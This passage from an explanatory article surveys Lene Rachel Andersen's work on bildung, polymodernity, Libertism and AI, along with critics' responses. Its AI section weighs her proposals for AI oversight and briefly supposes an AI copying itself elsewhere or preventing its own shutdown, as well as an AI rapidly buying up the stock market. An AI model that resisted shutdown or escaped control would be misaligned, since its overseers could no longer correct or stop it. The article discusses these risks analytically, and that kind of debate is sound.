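Andersen advises a bookkeeping teacher to wait until a quarter of the course is over before bringing up the Rose, so that people first get what they came for. The teacher then explains it in 10 to 15 minutes and gives the students two minutes of silence to mark where they expect to use what they are learning. In a ceramics class, the Rose can take up the last 15 minutes. She advises against offering a course on the Rose itself because she doubts that anyone would sign up. Instead, she suggests a title like "Where is your job in 5 years?" with an expert from each domain. She also proposes hiring unemployed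 graduates in groups of seven to ten to solve a local problem, with retired professors as mentors.

Andersen writes that the paper is based on philosophy rather than hands-on experience, and that nobody had used the Rose as a teaching tool in this way before. She asked educators to try it and report back.

The paper appears to have interested educators and researchers. EAEA's *What is Bildung?* mentions translations of the summary, and the project went on to cover democracy, digitalisation, sustainability and basic skills. ACE Aotearoa, an adult education body in New Zealand, described the paper's four pillars to its members. *Bildung in Germany and Its Implications for Chinese Adult Language Education* (华, 2023) combined Andersen's ideas with those of Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian education reformer. This evidence does not show whether students gained anything from the Rose.

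### Criticism from adult education researchers

In February 2022, as part of a Finnish conference on adult education, a group of researchers held an online seminar about what they called the "Bildung-gospel". They invited Andersen and Cieslak to speak. *Bildung-gospels and adult education* (Heikkinen, Kannisto and Molzberger, 2022) reports that the seminar drew more than 100 participants from 20 countries.

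Palle Rasmussen of Aalborg University objected that bildung had mostly promoted the values of elites, in a form inaccessible to working-class people. Andersen has a partial answer in her paper, where she writes that the German thinkers had given little thought to peasants or workers. She sees correcting that as the whole point of folk-bildung.

Her answer to Christian Stifter of the Austrian Archives for Adult Education is weaker. He described *Volksbildung* (the German counterpart of "folk-bildung") as an egalitarian tradition of secular, scientific education for workers, and said that the individualistic idea of bildung had developed in opposition to it. In her paper, Andersen dismisses the word as East German indoctrination. Her omission of the tradition Stifter described is strange, because the Austrian adult education centres were a partner in her project.

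Heikkinen and colleagues concluded that Andersen and like-minded groups pick what suits them from the literature and largely ignore critical research. This criticism seems fair when it comes to the history. They also called the activities "predominantly business-driven", without offering financial evidence, and warned of potentially nationalist and racist implications. The seminar's title was not neutral either, since it asked whether the gospel was "a salvation to wicked problems".

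### Can anyone assess bildung?

Andersen thinks teachers can test transferable knowledge but not morality, because only life shows how a person will behave under pressure. In the 2021 paper she tells educators to ask whether a person understands more, finds life more meaningful with age, feels able to act as a citizen and is curious about the larger circles, rather than how much bildung the person has. This is sensible advice, but these questions are still about how someone is developing, and the person answering may be wrong. Andersen warns that people who learn about Kegan's stages tend to place themselves near the top.

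She is less cautious about other people. The same paper assigns Hitler's followers to the lower stages of Schiller, Kohlberg and Kegan, and places intolerant "woke" students at one of Kohlberg's middle stages. She says well-educated Nazis had knowledge without bildung. That may be true of many of them, but her only evidence for their immaturity is the behaviour she uses it to explain. The same problem arises with Kold's farmhands. She also suggests that people may argue against the higher stages because they have not reached them, which makes it hard to disagree with her without seeming immature.

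Kohlberg worked out his stages largely by asking people what someone should do in made-up dilemmas. If Andersen is right that only real life reveals a person's morality, those interviews measured how people reason about morals, not how moral they are, and her own use of the stages has the same weakness.

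## Later books, views on artificial intelligence and current role, 2019 to 2026

*Bildung: Keep Growing* is the second book in a trilogy that Nordic Bildung published in English. The first, *Metamodernity: Meaning and Hope in a Complex World* (2019), is about the kind of culture Andersen thinks people now need, and the third, *Libertism: Grasping the 21st Century* (2022), is about freedom. She has discussed the first and third books at length with Jim Rutt, an American podcaster who disagrees with her about religion, postmodernism and many other subjects.

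### The four cultural codes

*Metamodernity* starts from a practical worry that Andersen described on The Jim Rutt Show in November 2020. For about 200 years, she said, what people learned in their youth stayed useful for most of their lives. Now a qualification can go out of date within five or ten years, and governments behave as if nation states still fully controlled money and information. People who struggle to adapt become anxious and angry, and enough of them can make a society unstable. Andersen thinks people would cope better if they drew on the whole human past.

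She divides that past into four cultural codes. From each code, people learn what good behaviour is, how to understand the world and what they can know about it. People under each code also have their own idea of the sacred, by which she means the highest principle that organises a society.

| Code | Period and scale | What people hold sacred | What Andersen would keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
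| Indigenous | Most of the human past; bands of 20 to 50, later villages of up to about 2,000 | Nature and its spirits | A sense of belonging to nature; small groups where everyone knows everyone |
| Premodern | Bronze and Iron Ages; walled cities of 5,000 to 100,000 | Gods, later one God | Religious stories, rituals and art; trust between strangers; thrift |
| Modern | From the printing press and the steam engine; nations of millions | Science, individual freedom, democracy, human rights | All of these, and the rule of law |
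| Postmodern | Roughly the last 30 to 50 years | Little except deconstruction, the habit of taking ideas apart | The ability to step outside one's own culture and examine it |

Andersen wants to combine the best of all four, and what is best depends on the setting, especially the size of the group. Twenty people can settle their own affairs by talking, but she calls it corruption when twenty people decide for a million and collect favours in return. Religion can guide a household, but members of parliament have to argue on secular grounds because a revelation is not open to negotiation. She thinks the Taliban combine them the wrong way, using digital technology to enforce a premodern order.

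Group size is a usable test, but it does not cover most of her choices. She keeps religious ritual but takes religion out of government, and she keeps the old stories but drops violent patriarchy. Her standard in these cases is equal rights, which she counts as modern. She therefore seems to choose mostly by the modern code, and the result looks more like an enriched modernity than an equal blend of all four codes.

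Rutt doubts the lessons Andersen draws from indigenous cultures. He points out that early hunters in North America probably wiped out some of the large, slow animals, and that people with sharpened sticks could not do much worse. If he is right, these hunters lived within nature's limits mainly because they lacked the power to exceed them, and their beliefs might not restrain people with bulldozers. Andersen argues that people protect what they feel attached to, and that arguments about sustainability rarely move anyone who lacks that attachment.

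He also denies that anyone lives in a postmodern world, since he has never met a postmodern plumber or farmer. Andersen partly agrees, because she thinks a society built on deconstruction would fall apart. That makes it odd to list postmodernism beside three codes that people have used to run societies.

#### The historians' objection

Andersen knows that historians dislike such broad periods. On The Jim Rutt Show in January 2024 (*Transcript of EP 220*), she grants that eras overlap and that nobody can name the day the Bronze Age ended. She has variously dated the start of the postmodern era to the early twentieth century, about 50 years ago and the 1990s. She defends the four codes as a useful lens and says she also has a more detailed scheme of eight.

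The blurred dates are easier to answer than the objection that societies within one period may have differed too much for any single code to describe them. Andersen presents hunter-gatherers as egalitarian because a band of 20 is too small for a hierarchy. David Graeber and David Wengrow argued in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that prehistoric societies varied far more than this, and that some switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. In *Libertism*, Andersen uses a term she learned from their book, "schismogenesis", for the way neighbouring groups exaggerate their differences. She still kept the four codes when she reissued *Metamodernity* in 2023.

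Jarche (2019), in *metamodernity*, compared Andersen's scheme to David Ronfeldt's TIMN model, in which societies also build on earlier forms, starting as tribes and adding institutions, markets and networks.

### From metamodernity to polymodernity

The reissue, *Polymodernity*, came out in November 2023 with only slight changes to the text. Andersen changed the title because people kept confusing her idea with metamodernism. She had taken that word from two Dutch cultural theorists, Timotheus Vermeulen and Robin van den Akker, who wrote in 2010 about a mood that combines modern sincerity with postmodern irony. Most metamodernists work with two codes, the modern and the postmodern, while she works with four, and "poly" means many. She says the new name has made it easier to join their discussions.

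Metamodernists also differ among themselves. In *Metamodernism and the Perception of Context*, an essay for Systems Souls Society, Jonathan Rowson describes metamodernism as a way of perceiving what it is like to live in "a time between worlds". His description is closer to a sensibility than to Andersen's list of things to keep.

She disagrees more sharply with Hanzi Freinacht, the pen name of Daniel Görtz and Emil Ejner Friis. On episode 165 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, recorded in September 2022, she said they had turned metamodernism into a political ideology that builds on theories of personal development, including those of the American writer Ken Wilber. Their work uses stage theory, which ranks ways of thinking from simpler to more complex.

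Andersen accepts stages of maturity in individuals, as *The Nordic Secret* shows, but refuses to match them to periods of history. She argues that any band of hunter-gatherers can include wise and emotionally mature people, and that some of the most intolerant people today belong to movements that preach tolerance. She concedes that some societies hold people back. The rulers of an Iron Age city and the medieval Church had little use for independent minds.

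A stage theorist could build on that concession by claiming only that some societies demand or encourage more complex thinking from more people, not that every modern person is wiser than every hunter-gatherer. Andersen has not always refused to rank cultures, and she has come close to this view herself. In *Baade-Og* she compared humanity to a person growing up, and in 2020 she said that people who could not yet handle responsibility in a large society might live by the indigenous code. Refusing to rank cultures is the better position, because it is almost impossible to assess the maturity of people who died thousands of years ago.

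### *Libertism*

Andersen uses the word "libertism" for a framework that balances different kinds of freedom. She thought she had invented the word until she found a reference to it in an old dictionary, from the seventeenth century as she remembers it. Rutt found that nineteenth-century writers had used it to mean libertinism, or sexual indulgence.

Andersen begins the book by asking what people are free to change. She describes 18 patterns in four groups (matter, life, mind and culture), which she takes from the American psychologist Gregg Henriques. People cannot change gravity. They can damage living systems but probably cannot design better ones, and they can influence the mind only within limits. They can remake culture, including money and capitalism, at least in principle. The book's blurb, as given in Ex Libris' *Libertism*, makes the same division and lists the economy and the internet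 among the systems people can design as they please. Rutt objects that people mostly tend and nudge such systems, as gardeners do. Andersen agrees with him more than with her blurb, saying that legislators design the parts, which then interact in ways nobody foresaw.

She then describes 21 freedoms. They include freedoms *from* something, such as coercion, and freedoms *to* do something. A balance between these protects political freedoms, such as freedom of speech. Political freedoms in turn support the institutions that allow existential freedom, her term here for bildung. None of the 21 is absolute, and she thinks people need all of them. One is the freedom to fail, because people who are never allowed to make a mistake cannot grow up.

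Andersen's central paradox is that more freedom brings more obligation. Social media, for example, let one person speak to millions. Andersen thinks people with that reach have a duty to speak up against racism, misogyny and antisemitism, and she prefers this to having software delete offensive posts. Likewise, she thinks everyone should be able to vote at 18, but people should expect one another to know by then how their democracy works.

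Andersen does not want to deny ignorant people the vote or limit offensive speech, although her argument could sound as if people must earn their freedoms. The obligations are moral, so they depend on people accepting them. She guesses that the same 5 or 10 per cent of Danes do most of the work in associations, school boards and local politics. If she is right, more freedom may create more obligations without increasing the number of people who meet them.

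She also asks for balance in politics, treating socialism, conservatism and liberalism as expressions of different temperaments, each with a valid point. Balance does not determine which freedom should give way when two conflict, but she is definite that communities may live by their own traditional or egalitarian customs as long as everyone has the right to leave.

The book ends with two possible futures. In the polymodern one (which Andersen still called metamodern in 2022), everyone has access to nature and a meaningful life. In the hypermodern one, technology, markets and brute force control everyone except perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. The blurb of *Libertism* likewise contrasts freedom and "lush nature" with a world where "a handful of people own the algorithms". This choice is too easy, because hardly anyone would pick the second future. AI enthusiasts expect the technology to spread wealth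 and end dangerous work. Rutt, who is no utopian, would like robots to replace the children who mine coltan in Congo. Andersen's two futures do not settle the real disagreement, which is about which policies and technologies lead to which future.

### Artificial intelligence

Andersen was writing about AI by February 2015. In *Tomorrow's technology will lead to sweeping changes in society*, Andersen and Rasmussen (2015) listed AI, biotechnology, information technology and nanotechnology as forces that could transform society. They described the rule of law, schools, banks and capitalism as products of the industrial age. In *Metamodernity*, Andersen named AI as one of several approaching tipping points, along with climate change, mass extinction and the replacement of millions of workers by software, robots and drones.

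By September 2022 she was asking what the state would tax if machines did most of the work. Feudal rulers taxed land and wealth, and governments came to depend on taxing wages only after the steam engine had created mass employment. Governments could tax profits, property or consumption more heavily, but the problem is serious for a welfare state that relies on income tax.

She bases her question of whether AI and capitalism can coexist on a weaker scenario, in which a very fast AI starts trading on the stock exchange and owns everything within half an hour. Speed alone would not be enough, because the AI would need willing sellers, its own buying would drive up prices, and exchanges can halt trading. She also fears that ownership will concentrate more slowly among a few companies, which is much more plausible.

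#### Her proposals for controlling AI

Andersen made her most specific proposals in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 166*, she said that people lose control when they let AI act without human oversight, and that they needed laws and institutions before the technology arrived. She proposed:

- an off switch on every AI system;
- a recorder, like the black box in an aircraft, that tracks how a system reached each decision;
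- a check before release, perhaps by another algorithm, that the system does only what people allow it to do;
- oversight of the companies and governments that develop AI, with global rules.

She said she did not know whether the switch and the recorder were technically possible. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had already proposed similar requirements for high-risk systems, which would have to keep logs and let a person stop them. Andersen wanted both requirements to apply to all AI.

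The recorder would be harder to build than a flight recorder. Investigators can read a flight recorder because they know what altitude and airspeed mean. A full record of a neural network's calculations would contain billions of numbers, and investigators could not use most of them to work out why the system made a choice. An off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere or prevented the shutdown. The check before release is also hard to reconcile with her distrust of algorithms, unless a person makes the final decision.

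Rutt thought Andersen was worrying about the wrong property. He was alarmed by AI that rewrites itself, not by a mining robot that makes its own decisions but can only dig for ore inside a fixed area. Andersen replied that someone could hack a robot that goes online for updates. That is a fair answer, though the danger then comes from the hacker rather than from the robot's autonomy.

In the same conversation she cited predictions from two mathematical papers that exponential growth would end in some kind of singularity, a point where existing trends break down, in 2027 or 2029. Rutt told her to be very sceptical of such precise dates because they depend entirely on their assumptions. The earlier date is now only weeks away, but her warning that political institutions would struggle to keep up does not depend on it.

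#### Justice, compassion and code

In an undated statement for the Global Compassion Coalition, Andersen wrote that people should not hand decisions over to algorithms and AI, because to them justice and compassion are "just binary code among other binary code". But the use of binary code proves little about what a computer can do, since a computer can find a tumour in a medical scan stored the same way. A stronger reply is that human officials are often neither just nor compassionate, so a system that made fewer unfair decisions might serve people better even if it felt nothing.

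Her principle is easier to defend as a principle about responsibility. When an official refuses someone asylum, a court can demand reasons and a minister can dismiss the official. Neither can do this to a program, so a person has to remain answerable for its output.

Andersen returned to AI in the 30 January episode of The Jim Rutt Show (2024). She now treated the response to AI as a moral question, including whether society should continue with the technology at all. She linked this to a complaint she had used the Bildung Rose to make, that rich countries have stopped discussing what ought to be.

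Moral agreement might not be enough, however, because a company or government could accept that slowing down was right and still press on if it expected its rivals to do the same. Andersen sees part of this problem. In 2022 she warned about China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030 and called for global regulation, but she did not explain how to get China to agree to it.

#### Merging with machines

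In the 2024 episode Andersen also rejected the idea that people should merge with machines, arguing that they would be bored. She said people enjoy learning most when something is new but connects with what they already know, and linked this to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on the zone just beyond a learner's present ability. She argued that someone with a chip that supplied all the knowledge on the internet would have nothing left to discover and would become depressed. She thinks constant artificial pleasure would not help, because even sex would be dull without some effort.

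By her own theory, though, a chip could supply only transferable knowledge, such as French grammar, and not what a person learns from heartbreak or raising a child. Knowing more facts also tends to raise new questions, as it does for scientists. And people could use implants for much smaller purposes, such as helping someone who is paralysed to speak. Her argument works against one extreme version of merging but mostly does not apply to the others.

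#### People alive now and people in the far future

In that episode, Andersen also criticized the claim that the happiness of a billion billion people a million years from now outweighs that of the eight billion alive today. She wondered whether the people who believe this lack children or relationships, but that does not address their argument.

The claim is an extreme form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a major moral priority. A longtermist would reply that suffering matters equally whenever it happens, and that even a small chance of protecting so many people is therefore very valuable. Andersen accepts some of this, since the outermost of her Circles of Belonging is life in the future. Much of what longtermists recommend, such as preventing pandemics and keeping control of AI, would also protect people alive now.

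The two sides disagree about whether a large enough number of future people could justify sacrificing living people, and whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Someone can answer no to both questions and still want to leave a habitable planet to whoever is born later. That position would fit Andersen's work well, but she didn't argue for it when she condemned the longtermists on the podcast.

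### Current posts

According to the Club of Rome's profile, Andersen is president of Nordic Bildung and one of the founders of the Global Bildung Network. It also lists her as an adjunct senior industry fellow at RMIT University in Australia, but gives no start date or description of the post. The profile credits her with 22 books since 2005, and the latest publication it names is the 2024 edition of *The Nordic Secret*. The Jim Rutt Show links to her essay "Polymodern Economics" in its notes for the 2024 episode.
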